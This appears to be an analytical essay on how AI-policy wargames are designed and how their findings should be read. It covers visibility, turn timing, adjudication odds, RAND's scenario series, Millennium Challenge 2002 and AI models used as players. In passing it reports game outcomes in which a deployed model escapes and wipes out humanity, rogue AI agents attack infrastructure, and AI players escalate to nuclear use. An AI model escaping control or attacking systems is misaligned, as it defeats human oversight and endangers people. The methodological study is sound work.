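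Cards can also contradict one another. In June 2023, more than three years after the first COVID-19 cases, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and most of those that had taken a side did so with low confidence. A pandemic exercise in which the players quickly learn where the virus came from gives them information that the real government never had.

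Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Suppose China is as likely as not to be behind an attack, and two independent reports, each right 70% of the time, both blame China. The probability that they are correct is about 84%. If both reports rest on the same intercepted message, the probability is only 70%. Players can ask whether the reports share a source if they get each one on a separate card, but not if they hear a single merged summary.

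Expert briefings also change how seriously people take a threat. In *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) reported that participants in RAND's early information warfare exercises took weaknesses in information systems more seriously as they learned about them and debated the implications. Molander and colleagues conceded that the problem might still prove hypothetical, because commercial developers might fix the weaknesses themselves. The participants' concern may have grown because they learned something true, or because they spent hours discussing one danger. AI exercises probably have the same effect, on top of the extra attention their players already give the subject. Organisers could reduce the effect by having a second expert argue that the threat is overstated, and by asking players for their opinions before and after the briefing.

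### What players would learn from other people

Exercises can also leave out people who tell a real government a great deal. An American national security adviser can call the head of an AI company, a former colleague who now works there, or a counterpart in London. Security companies and cloud providers often detect an intrusion before any government does. In a small game, one or two players represent an entire company, and the government hears nothing from it unless those players choose to speak.

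Players in Cyber Surprise could not establish how far comparable American models had progressed. Real officials would also struggle to judge whether a company was exaggerating, but they could have called several companies within the hour and compared the answers. A facilitator could give players two such calls per turn and play the role of whoever they called. This would also test whether the players thought to call the right person.

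Governments also get information from their allies. CEPA says the UK and the United States agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing advanced models, including by sharing evaluation methods and exchanging staff. A British player in an exercise with no American player therefore lacks one of the UK's best sources of information. Participants in the European exercises debated whether to share threat intelligence with a small group of trusted countries or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. In an exercise with only one government, nobody can respond to an offer to share intelligence, so the players weigh the risk of sharing without receiving anything in return.

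On balance, leaving out every private channel probably understates what a government can learn about its own companies, because even a misleading phone call can reveal that something has happened. But the omission also spares players the rumours, self-interested advice from company executives and warnings that come to nothing that a real president receives, so it does not always make a government look weaker.

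### Setting visibility from evidence

A designer can avoid much of the guesswork by listing the questions players are likely to ask and working out who could answer each one in reality. Four questions come up in almost every AI exercise.

| What players want to know | Who could tell a real government | A reasonable starting assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who carried out a cyberattack | Intelligence agencies and security companies | Suspicions within days, an official finding after weeks or months |
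| What an unreleased domestic model can do | The developer, and testers who have access to the model | The developer's account at once, test results only where testers have access |
| What a foreign laboratory has built | Spies, published research, people who have left | An estimate with a stated level of confidence, some of it out of date |
| How far an attack has spread | The companies that run the affected networks | Partial reports that grow over several days |

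Exercise designers can base the delays on past cases. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the company discovered it in November 2014. The British and American governments took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Governments often reach a private conclusion earlier, so these delays are at the slow end of the range. Even so, the one week between an attack and a confirmed culprit in Robot Insurgency is short, particularly for a kind of culprit nobody has encountered before.

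Designers should also decide separately what each country's government knows. A single "Europe" player who receives the same briefing as the American team has far better information than most European governments. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes awareness of frontier AI as uneven across European governments and institutions. Designers could reflect this by giving the European player a shorter briefing half a turn later. A British player could receive test results that the European player has to request.

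The table's assumptions will go out of date as governments hire testers and companies become more secretive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI research has become much less open in recent years, and that people who see only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of it. Exercise designers have the same problem, because they rarely know what a government's classified testers have found. Designers can ask former officials to review the briefing and mark each item as something they would have known on the first day, after a week, or never.

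Organisers also need to control what the briefer says during play. If one group asks whether the attackers used an American model and the briefer improvises a yes, that group knows something the others don't. The briefer can keep the runs comparable by using an answer sheet and adding each new reply to it. "We don't know yet" should be one of the most frequent answers.

The most informative exercise would vary how much the government can see. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend that policymakers continue to wargame scenarios and that the government expand its pool of AI expertise and its access. An organiser could combine the two recommendations by running the second turn of Two Moonshots with two kinds of group, one given only the company's claim and the other also given a report from government testers with a known error rate.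 If both kinds of group recommended the same response, testers would be a lower priority than participants in the original sessions believed. If the groups with the report agreed sooner or asked for less drastic measures, the organiser would have some evidence of the testers' value. The organiser would need several groups of each kind, since two groups of a dozen people will often disagree even when they have the same information.

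## Setting the clock and deciding whether an order works

Even if a government player knows that a company is training a dangerous model and has the legal power to stop it, the designer still has to decide how long the order takes and whether it works. Exercises differ widely on timing. A turn represents two years in Intelligence Rising and one to three months in the AI Futures Project's exercise, while the two meetings in Robot Insurgency are a week apart. Most organisers leave the facilitator to decide on the spot whether the order works.

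### Turn length and delay

The facilitator of Intelligence Rising resolves every team's moves together, so a law that needs 18 months takes effect at the same time as an emergency order that would take only an afternoon. Both use one policy action, so the emergency order loses its main advantage, speed. Statutes do well in the game's two-year turns, which are often long enough to pass a law and bring it into force.

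Long turns also hide the order of events. A company that needs three months to train a model could train eight in a two-year turn. If the government passes a licensing law in the same turn, the facilitator has to decide whether it took effect before the first model or after the last. What the state can do may depend entirely on this ruling, and players may not notice that the facilitator made one.

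AI progress in the game is faster than the designers' own median estimates, which makes governments look even slower. At double speed, two years' worth of progress happens during a law's 12-month delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they wanted players to conclude that progress might outpace their expectations. Another reason was that a game that reaches advanced AI sooner can keep a familiar geopolitical setting throughout. The facilitators later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was closer to events than they had intended, so the distortion is smaller than the design implies, at least for the years up to 2024.

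Slow policy also loses points. In the facilitators' example, global stability starts at seven out of ten and drops to two or three by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI and hostile moves between the United States and China. Neglect does less damage in *REAIM War Game*, a game about military AI that de Nooijer and Stolk wrote for an international summit at the request of two Dutch ministries. In that game, stability that no event has affected moves halfway back towards equilibrium at the end of each turn. The same slow government could therefore look incompetent in the first game and adequate in the second.

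A week's gap rules out most slow policy instruments. Congress can occasionally legislate that fast. It authorised force against those behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 within three days, and the president signed the text four days later. But that text was very short, and the players in Robot Insurgency had no Congress to ask.

A one-week interval also makes an emergency order look better than it would over a longer period, because a week is enough time to announce a shutdown but usually too short for lawsuits, shortages and workarounds to appear. RAND reports that participants expected their emergency measures to have significant effects on the economy and society, and wanted estimates of those effects. The second briefing was written in advance, so it could not include the effects of their own measures. Organisers could show these effects by adding a third turn set three months later.

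Some designers skip time between turns. De Nooijer and Stolk's game has three turns of six to 12 months each, with a jump of several years after each one so that new AI capabilities can appear. If a turn lasted nine months and a jump three years, governments could act in only about a quarter of the period from the first turn to the last. Players might reasonably conclude that governments were always behind. A facilitator could reduce this effect by asking each government to choose one policy before each jump and pursue it throughout.

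### How long recent laws took

Designers can base delays on the dates of real measures. The first row below is an order under existing powers, and the others are laws.

| Measure | Signed or issued | In force | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US controls on exports of advanced chips to China | 7 October 2022 | In stages from 7 to 21 October 2022 | Up to two weeks |
| California's SB 53, on safety at frontier AI companies | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Three months |
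| Federal Take It Down Act, duty on platforms to remove intimate deepfakes | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, on safety at frontier AI companies | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Just over 12 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | About 42 and 50 months |

The delay after signature is only part of the time a law takes. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it about six months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after that, which is more than three turns of Intelligence Rising. Some bills never become law, such as an earlier and stricter AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

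A law's start date can also change after the law is signed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. A game in which signed laws can't be delayed overstates what governments can do. Designers could let a company use an action to seek a postponement, which would also give company players a more realistic way to resist regulation than hiding from it.

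The same law can take effect almost immediately in one exercise and too late to matter in another. The delay before the RAISE Act takes effect lasts about half a turn in Intelligence Rising. In the AI Futures Project's exercise it would last at least four turns, and if every turn represented a single month, the session would end before the law took effect. Both games would represent the law's dates accurately. Readers told that "regulation came too late" should therefore check how much time the exercise covered before drawing a conclusion about regulators.

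A simple remedy is to set a date when each order takes effect. The facilitator could allow two weeks for an export control under existing law, a year for a state statute and three or more years for a large European regulation, then announce each measure in the turn when its date arrives. Players who want something sooner would have to choose a faster and usually narrower instrument, as real governments do. However, these dates are based mostly on ordinary times, and a legislature may move much faster just after a catastrophe.

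### Who rules on an order

The simplest way to decide whether an order works is to let the facilitator judge. This takes seconds and can handle orders that no designer foresaw. But it makes a government's capacity depend on one person's view of the world, and facilitators of Intelligence Rising have ruled differently even on nationalisation. Avin and colleagues ended their early games with a debrief in which players could record disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. This safeguard takes little effort, and after-action reports would be more useful if they included those disagreements.

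Rolling dice adds chance to a ruling but doesn't make it better informed, because somebody still has to set the odds. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators roll dice to decide American elections, taking into account the state of the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. The roll keeps them from choosing the winner outright, but they still decide who is more likely to win.

When chance decides whether an order works, a single session is a poor guide to how often it would. If a halt order has a 60% chance of working, it will fail in at least three of four sessions about 18% of the time, and someone reading those results would probably conclude that such orders usually fail. Organisers can avoid this problem by publishing the odds along with the results.

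In the rules by de Nooijer and Stolk, the facilitator sets an order's chance of success in steps of 10%, and a roll of a ten-sided die decides whether it succeeds. The size of the gap between the target and the roll affects the side effects. If the target is six, a roll of two means that the order succeeds and may bring extra benefits, while a nine means that it fails and probably does some harm. A roll of zero, which counts as ten, leads to a second roll, and half of those second rolls produce a "critical miss", a further mishap that the facilitator describes. Every order therefore has a 5% chance of such a mishap, however long the government spent planning it.

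In the same game, teams submit written orders for cyberspace, and facilitators may carry out an unclear order according to their own reading of it. The rules compare this to real miscommunication and poor planning. The method is a good way to represent a bureaucracy, because vague orders risk being misread. An AI exercise could use it for orders to any agency that no player represents.

In an opposed roll, each side rolls a die and adds a bonus for its strength. This suits hacking, where the result depends on the effort of both attacker and defender. In Intelligence Rising, allies can pool their cyber power for defence and still lose to an unlucky roll. The method is less suited to orders that fail for internal reasons, because there is no opponent to roll against. An export control might fail, for example, because the licensing office is short of staff.

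Some matrix games use argument to decide whether an action works. A player says what the government does, what result it expects and why it should work, and other players give reasons why it should fail. In one common version, the player then rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of seven or more, after the facilitator adds one for each strong argument in favour and subtracts one for each strong argument against. The chance of success is 58% when the arguments are evenly balanced, 72% with one net argument in favour and 42% with one net argument against. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term "matrix games" differently, for games in which tables help an adjudicator compare the resources behind each action.

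This method uses what players know, which is its great strength for a subject with so little data. But it also makes the government only as capable as the person arguing for it. A former deputy secretary who can name the statute, the agency and a precedent might earn three points and a 92% chance of success, while a student who gives the same order without those reasons stays at 58%. The odds also depend on which other teams are playing. If China and two companies have players, three teams may have reasons to argue against an American order, while nobody represents the agencies that could explain how to carry it out.

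A panel of experts can rule instead. Each member writes down an estimate before the discussion, so that the most senior one doesn't set the answer for everybody, and the facilitator takes the middle figure. If three experts each have a 70% chance of being right about whether an order would work, and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if they all once worked in the same department. Panels are also slow: four teams with two policy actions each produce eight orders a turn, so at five minutes an order the players would wait 40 minutes. It makes more sense to keep a panel for the two or three orders on which the ending depends. An AI referee would be faster but has problems of its own.

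### One halt order, three rulings

The choice of method can matter more than anything the players do. Take an American order to halt a large training run.

In the simplest game, the facilitator lets the order take effect because the group is short of time. The chance of success is 100%.

In the second game, the government and the company each roll a six-sided die. The government adds one to its roll for its greater power, but it loses ties. It wins in 21 of the 36 combinations, or 58%. If it won ties, its chance would rise to 26 in 36, or 72%.

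In the third game, the facilitator divides the order into five steps and estimates each step's chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials notice the training run | 90% | 90% |
| The president and the departments agree to halt it | 80% | 72% |
| The order is lawful, or no court suspends it in time | 70% | 50% |
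| An agency manages to carry it out | 80% | 40% |
| The company obeys | 75% | 30% |

These five inputs and the bonus of one in the second game are invented, but they show how much the designer's choice of method can change the result. Over ten sessions, the same order would stop the training run ten times, about six times or three times. Identical play could produce a report that "governments proved able to halt dangerous training" or one that "governments mostly failed to halt it."

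The chain isn't necessarily the most accurate of the three. Small errors in the same direction can change its result a lot. If every input were ten points higher, the total would be 55%, and if every input were ten points lower, it would be 15%. A designer can also lower the total by adding steps. A sixth step with a 90% chance would reduce it to 27%, even if one of the other steps already covered it. The training run can also stop when the order fails. If the company would halt voluntarily in a fifth of those cases, because of bad publicity or nervous investors, the run stops 44% of the time.

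Estimating each step separately shows where the state is weak. If a new statute raised the chance of the order surviving in court from 70% to 95%, the order's overall chance of working would rise from 30% to 41%, so it would still be more likely to fail than succeed. A single die roll for the whole order would not allow this comparison. Rolling for each step and stopping at the first failure takes about a minute, and the facilitator can then tell the players whether the judge or the company stopped them.

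If a 12-week training run began on the first day and each of the five steps in the chain took two weeks, the halt would come after ten weeks, with two weeks of training left. If each step took three weeks, the halt would come after 15 weeks, when the model would already exist. The order would have "worked" in both cases, so the facilitator should also rule on how long it took.

### The Paris game and the price of an order

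An order can also work and have bad consequences, which someone has to estimate. In a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, the game had reached 2026 when an American ban on chip exports led a moderator to raise the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TIME's reporter, who watched the session, does not mention any check on whether the ban itself would succeed.

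Giving an order such a drawback is reasonable, since a chip ban without one would teach players that export controls have no downside. The link to Taiwan has some support from other sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in around a third of their most recent games, computing power was the main factor in Chinese action towards Taiwan, and that China then invaded and took over the island's main chip factories. But China's players in those games were responding to the same rules and often to the same facilitators, so the games can't establish that a real ban would make an invasion more likely. A ban might equally make Beijing more cautious, because a war could destroy the factories whose chips it still hoped to obtain.

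Players can also easily miss a downside that takes the form of a higher risk. Suppose a ban raises the chance of an invasion from 5% to 15% in each turn. There is still an 85% chance that no invasion happens in the next turn and the ban looks like a clear success. In Paris the moderator announced the change, so the players knew they had taken a risk even if the invasion never came. If a facilitator keeps the odds secret, players may learn the wrong lesson from a lucky roll.

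The game's ending depended on similar rulings. No team had spent anything on safety research in that turn, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that a catastrophe was a matter of time. In 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. TIME observes that the organisers' belief that AI will advance quickly and be dangerous is built into the rules. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong. The rulings suited that purpose, but they are weak evidence of how a real American ban would turn out.

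### When referees overrule the result

Dice and computers sometimes produce a result that the organisers can't accept. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million military exercise that Congress required. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, working with real and simulated forces. The exercise was set in 2007, and a team of 350 played the American side against an unnamed enemy in the Gulf, played by 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general.

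Van Riper attacked first, with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. The attack sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had the referees refloat them because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing and were available only within a 36-hour window.

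That was a sensible decision for training. But the exercise was also supposed to test new ways of fighting, and the referees kept intervening. They forbade Van Riper's side to shoot at American transport aircraft and made it place its air defences in the open. He stepped down as commander after six days. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says that the referees eventually counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and that they reached that number by working back from the minimum number of ships the American side needed to continue the exercise.

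Van Riper was not neutral, since he thought the new methods were dangerous and had set out to show it. But in its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command itself acknowledged that the referees constrained the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted". In the same report, it called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024), the Pentagon declassified part of Van Riper's own report, which detailed his objections, only after an 11-year request and a review by five agencies.

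Some of the less famous rulings in Van Riper's report are closer to the problems of an AI exercise:

- Between a preparatory stage and the start of play, American forces reached the Gulf unopposed, because the referees did not let the enemy lay mines or fire on ships during this jump in time.
- For the first two days, the referees restrained the enemy's leaders from making it unclear who spoke for their country. The American civilian agencies had too few people in the exercise to deal with the problem, and the main ones had other duties.
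- The referees refused to let terrorists shoot down a chartered aircraft because the computer that was processing the American deployment had too little memory to change it.
- The American side fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

All four made the American government look more capable. The second also removed what might have been the most useful finding, that a few days of diplomatic confusion could overwhelm the available civilian staff in a real crisis. The organisers made the crisis easier instead. The previous year's exercise had made a similar assumption about information. Referees expected future sensors to find the enemy's 21 buried missiles, so they ruled that the United States had destroyed them all, although the American commander never knew where they were.

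Overruling a simulation's result is sometimes justified. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare separately reviewed the attack on the fleet. He learned that a flaw in the simulation had prevented American ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so he removed those hits and found that one fewer ship would have been lost. He was correcting an error in the model, whereas the referees changed their result because the schedule required a surviving fleet.

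Facilitators of AI exercises are under the same pressure on a smaller scale. If a die roll starts a nuclear war in the first hour of a four-hour session, few of them will end the session there. They can accept and record the result, then restart play from a stated alternative, such as a crisis that stopped short of war. The report can then describe both outcomes. For Intelligence Rising, this would require adding columns to the form that facilitators fill in after each game for the order, the odds, the roll, the ruling and the reason for any difference between the ruling and the roll.

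## Separating what an exercise found from what its designers put in

A reader who knows an exercise's rules and rulings can examine how much of a finding the designers settled before play began. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government policy in the game Intelligence Rising tends to be reactive and slow. They point to the score for global stability, which starts at seven out of ten and falls to two or three by the fourth turn.

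### The lag built into Intelligence Rising

The report mixes what players did with the results the rules produced. Government teams mostly chose to deal with harms from AI after they appeared, and seldom regulated early. The fall in stability depends on those choices and also on the rules, which deduct points for harms that nobody deals with.

To estimate how much the rules contribute to the outcome, a designer can work through the game on paper with scripted moves for each government. Suppose stability starts at seven and AI products cause four new harms a turn, each of which lowers stability by half a point unless a government uses a policy action on it. The American and Chinese teams have four policy actions a turn between them. If they use all four on the harms, stability stays at seven, but neither government can sign a treaty, restrict chip exports or spy. If they use two, stability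 falls by a point a turn and reaches three after four turns. If they use none, it reaches zero during the fourth turn and everyone loses.

These numbers are invented, and in the real game hostile moves between the two countries also lower the score. Still, two governments that divide their attention evenly end up where the facilitators say most games end up, even if they are neither slow nor badly led. An organiser could work out a few such scripts in an hour and publish their endings next to the real results, so readers could see how much of the decline almost any government would have suffered.

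The designers also built in a lag that governments can avoid only by regulating early or investing in foresight. They justify it by comparing AI with cars and social media, and by citing the actual pace of AI progress.

The defence is reasonable, but regulation came late for both cars and social media. In August 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, Congress put American nuclear material under government ownership. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for splicing genes between organisms, about four years after the first such experiment and before anyone was known to have been harmed. Both technologies depended heavily on government money, which gave officials control they lack over private AI companies. Cars and social media may therefore be the better comparison, but a designer who started from nuclear power would have built a different game.

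The finding is still informative, particularly for a teaching game, because the rules gave governments a way to avoid the lag and players rarely took it. People who have two actions a turn, a rival at the next table and little time tend to put off prevention. The same may well apply to officials under similar pressure.

The game is much weaker evidence of how slowly real governments work. A law takes effect in the same turn that a team proposes it, so a government can be late only if it decides late. The game's governments could therefore be both slower to decide and quicker to carry out their decisions than real ones.

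Organisers could make the finding more precise by recording the turn in which a harm first appeared and the turn in which each government first acted on it. If governments acted before the harm in five games out of 40, readers could look at what players did differently in those five. The stability score can't show this because it combines the choices of two governments and the companies into one number.

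### What three facilitators remember

The evidence for the pattern comes mainly from the three facilitators' memory, and only 17 of the 43 games have documentation forms. The facilitators also wrote the rules, ruled on the players' orders and later described the patterns.

The facilitators know the game better than anyone and could notice things that a form wouldn't record. But a facilitator who expects governments to lag is more likely to remember the games in which they did. Structured elicitation can stop the most confident facilitator from determining everyone's answer, but it can't recover what all three missed or correct a belief they all share.

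Having forms for 17 of the 43 games helps less than it might seem to. If five of the 43 went against the usual pattern, a random draw of 17 would still have about a 7% chance of including none of those five. The documented games probably weren't a random draw, since a facilitator is more likely to fill in a form after a session that ended on time.

Statements such as "in most games" or "very rarely" are therefore fairly reliable, but a figure such as "around a third of recent games" is less reliable. Someone who had no part in the design could sort the forms and any player notes by outcome before seeing the facilitators' conclusions. That would take a few days' work and remove much of the doubt.

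### RAND's reports across scenarios

RAND has combined the results of many games in three reports. The report on loss of control covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and two about energy in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The European report covers 17 games held or set in Europe between October 2025 and February 2026. The report on economic disruption covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026.

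The totals add up to 69, but RAND probably ran fewer separate games than that. The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets of 26, and the energy scenario set in Europe may also be counted among the 17 European games. If two reports mention the same shortage, they may be drawing partly on the same conversation.

RAND describes every game in the series as set in a future in which advances in AGI "outpace governance". The main finding of the economic report is that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has". Players could say where the government would fail first and how badly, but they had little chance to find that it kept up, because the scenario assumed it would not.

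RAND's questions also steer participants toward reporting gaps. Its Robot Insurgency report lists three questions for the series: which issues participants were trying to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks somebody needs to write. A participant who thinks the existing tools would be enough has nothing to say in answer to the last two questions.

RAND asks this way because it wants to help governments prepare, and a list of gaps is more useful for that than a score. It also argues that because AGI's effects are so uncertain, Washington will probably make policy in response to crises rather than mainly through laws passed in advance. Every session therefore begins after prevention has failed or when nobody has tried it. Intelligence Rising makes a similar assumption by letting companies race ahead. If both series report that governments respond late,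 they agree partly because their designers started from similar assumptions.

A small change to the questions could produce a more informative result. Guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates American disaster response, has evaluators grade each capability in an exercise on four levels, from performed without challenges to unable to be performed. RAND's facilitator could give players a list of existing tools in the last ten minutes and ask them to grade each one on the same scale. If nearly every tool got the lowest grade in every session, that would be a stronger finding than a list of wishes. Planners would also learn something new if a tool usually got the top grade.

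### What recurs, and why

Several of RAND's reports identify the same shortages, for different reasons. Players ask for playbooks in every scenario, which is to be expected because RAND asks them which playbooks are missing. The reports on Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare both include requests for faster attribution of attacks, and both scenarios conceal who is responsible. Players would probably not make that request if the scenario named the attacker at the start.

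The wish for government experts who can examine advanced AI is harder to attribute to the design of the exercises. It came up when a company claimed to have reached AGI, when rogue agents attacked infrastructure and when a foreign power exploited public anger. After the economic games, RAND again recommended that the government learn to evaluate frontier AI itself and stop relying on what laboratories report. Players in a game about unemployment and tax revenue had less reason to think of this than players facing a rogue AI, so its appearance there is some evidence that the design did not produce it.

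The same is true of arrangements with AI companies. Players in Robot Insurgency thought the government might need partnerships with these companies because most AI talent works there. The Societal Warfare report recommends forming such partnerships before a crisis, and the economic report recommends playbooks for actions ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention. These needs seem to arise because companies build the AI in every scenario.

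Player selection could also produce this agreement. RAND chooses participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. The economic games brought together players from three continents who had worked in government, business, civil society or policy research. Many people in these fields already favoured more government testing of AI. If RAND had players rank five possible investments before the briefing and again at the end, and testing came first both times, the exercise would have recorded an opinion that the players brought with them.

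The number of players is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence, because people in the same room influence one another. If the opinions of players in one session have a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, 12 players provide about as much information as three people asked separately. The 119 participants in the ten sessions of Viral Uplift would then provide about as much as 28 people asked separately.

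Readers can check some conclusions without a game. Players in the economic scenarios worried that if AI raised output but not employment, tax revenue would shrink while demand for public spending rose. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages, so the concern is well founded. Higher profits would bring in more corporate and capital gains tax, and an economist could estimate how much of the loss this would cover. The game's contribution was to make former officials and business leaders consider the problem together.

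Funding may also have influenced the exercises. The loss-of-control report's donors include Longview, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), all of which have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. The economic and Societal Warfare reports drew on RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, and were just as pessimistic about the government's tools. So donors probably didn't affect the reports' conclusions. But they may have affected which crises RAND wrote scenarios about, because a donor who fears losing control of AI has more reason to fund a game about that than one in which AI causes modest problems and a regulator handles most of them.

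Combining the notes may also have hidden disagreement. For the economic report, notetakers used a standard template, an internal RAND AI tool summarised the results, and people checked the summary. A summary of 26 discussions tends to keep the common points and leave out individual objections. RAND says that players in nearly every game warned of job losses outrunning retraining and unemployment systems, which is close to a count. Readers could weigh the other points if the report gave similar counts for them, along with the number of sessions in which somebody disagreed.

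RAND considers the work unfinished. It plans to run one scenario enough times to look for trends before judging which policies are best for the government.

### Changing one setting at a time

Designers can address most of these problems by keeping the scenario fixed and changing one design setting. For example, half the groups play a government that can order a data centre offline, and the other half play one that can't. The briefing, roles and session length stay the same, and a coin toss decides which version each group plays. If the governments with the power contain the crisis more often, the power is the likely reason. A built-in lag or a gloomy scenario doesn't spoil the comparison, because both halves face it.

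The difficulty is running enough games. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of games needed to meet those standards depends heavily on how large the real difference is.

| Success rate without the power | Success rate with the power | Games needed with each version |
| --- | --- | --- |
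| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 90% | 20 |

Distinguishing 50% from 80% therefore takes a total of about 78 games. Intelligence Rising's 43 games took nearly four years, so one comparison would take about seven years at that rate. RAND has run hundreds of simulations and could run enough games, but about 1,000 participants would have to play the same scenario, and RAND has so far preferred to spread its sessions across many scenarios.

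Comparing a few games with and without a given power can reveal a rule that decides almost every outcome, but three games of each version are too few. If the government succeeds in all three games with the power and fails in all three without it, a split that clean, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. With four games of each version, the probability drops to about 3%.

Organisers can run fewer games by pairing them. The whole group plays the first turn together, then splits into two rooms for the second turn, and the government has the power in only one of them. Both rooms share the same history, so differences between groups matter less. If the success rates are again 50% and 80%, and the power never causes a government to fail where it would otherwise have succeeded, about 24 sessions would be enough. Each session needs around 20 players and two facilitators, who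 should swap versions between sessions so that a lenient facilitator doesn't always have the stronger government.

Having one group play the whole crisis twice is cheaper, but the second time the players will know how it ends and act on that knowledge. Some may also guess which result the organiser hopes for.

A finer measure than success or failure also helps, such as the number of days before the group gave its first order or the share of infected machines offline at the end. If the organiser chooses the measure before the first session, it usually takes fewer games than a yes-or-no result to show a difference between versions. The scorer shouldn't know which version a group played. Few AI exercises would need all of this, since a teaching game has no reason to test a hypothesis, but an organiser who wants to tell a minister that a new power would help does need it.

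### Using AI systems as players

AI systems can play 78 games in an afternoon, which makes them an attractive way to run a large number of games. In a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, researchers describe a wargame in which AI models made the decisions for Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models chose their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

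Giving Red new weapons had little effect, but changing its objective was enough to start a nuclear war. Designers of AI exercises tend to take more care over a government's powers and budget than over the aim written on its role card. The experiment suggests that they should test both. A finding that a government "proved willing to use force" may depend on whether the designers wrote "protect the public" or "win the race" on the card.

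Each version had only a few runs, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the objective or the models' own dispositions caused the escalation. Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations, but he gave players goals and a menu of moves, while Red and Blue began without goals and wrote their own moves. Testing four versions would separate the effects of the goals and the menu: both, goals only, menu only, and neither. At 39 runs each, that is 156 games, more than any human group would play, but a computer could finish them quickly.

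Running a game a thousand times with one model gives a precise result, but every run shares that model's habits, so the result may not hold for people. The researchers recommend comparing models from different companies, changing the prompts and calibrating the results against something outside the model. For a question about governments, that outside check would be a smaller number of games with human players. If a rule change shifted AI and human play in the same direction, an organiser could use AI players to screen 20 possible changes and test only the two or three most important ones with people.

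The models' habits can be quite specific. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for open-ended games that the investment firm In-Q-Tel built and has tested with the CIA. A small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character should have preferred another approach, while a larger one, GPT-3.5, did so less. If a comparison of government powers used the small model, it could find that military powers made no difference only because the model hardly used them.

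AI players also tend to make a state look better organised than it is. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about 24 hours. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI responded in one turn with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, an immediate ban on Arctic oil exports, staged media footage and secret undersea operations.

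Each turn represented about five hours. A real government would need its coast guard, foreign ministry, energy officials, state media and navy to agree and act within that time, and at least one of them would probably be late. The prompt called for a single national decision each turn and gave weights to the institutions, but none of them could refuse or botch its part. This overstates capacity much as having one person play the president does, and the model's speed strengthens the effect.

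Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the AI more measured than the Kremlin. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took disproportionate or emotional action. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave no weight to irrational behaviour, and partly to the large body of written theory on which such models are trained. The escalation penalty is a rule of the game, but a reader could mistake its effect for a finding about Russia. The model was already old when the report appeared, but a newer one would have received the same instructions.

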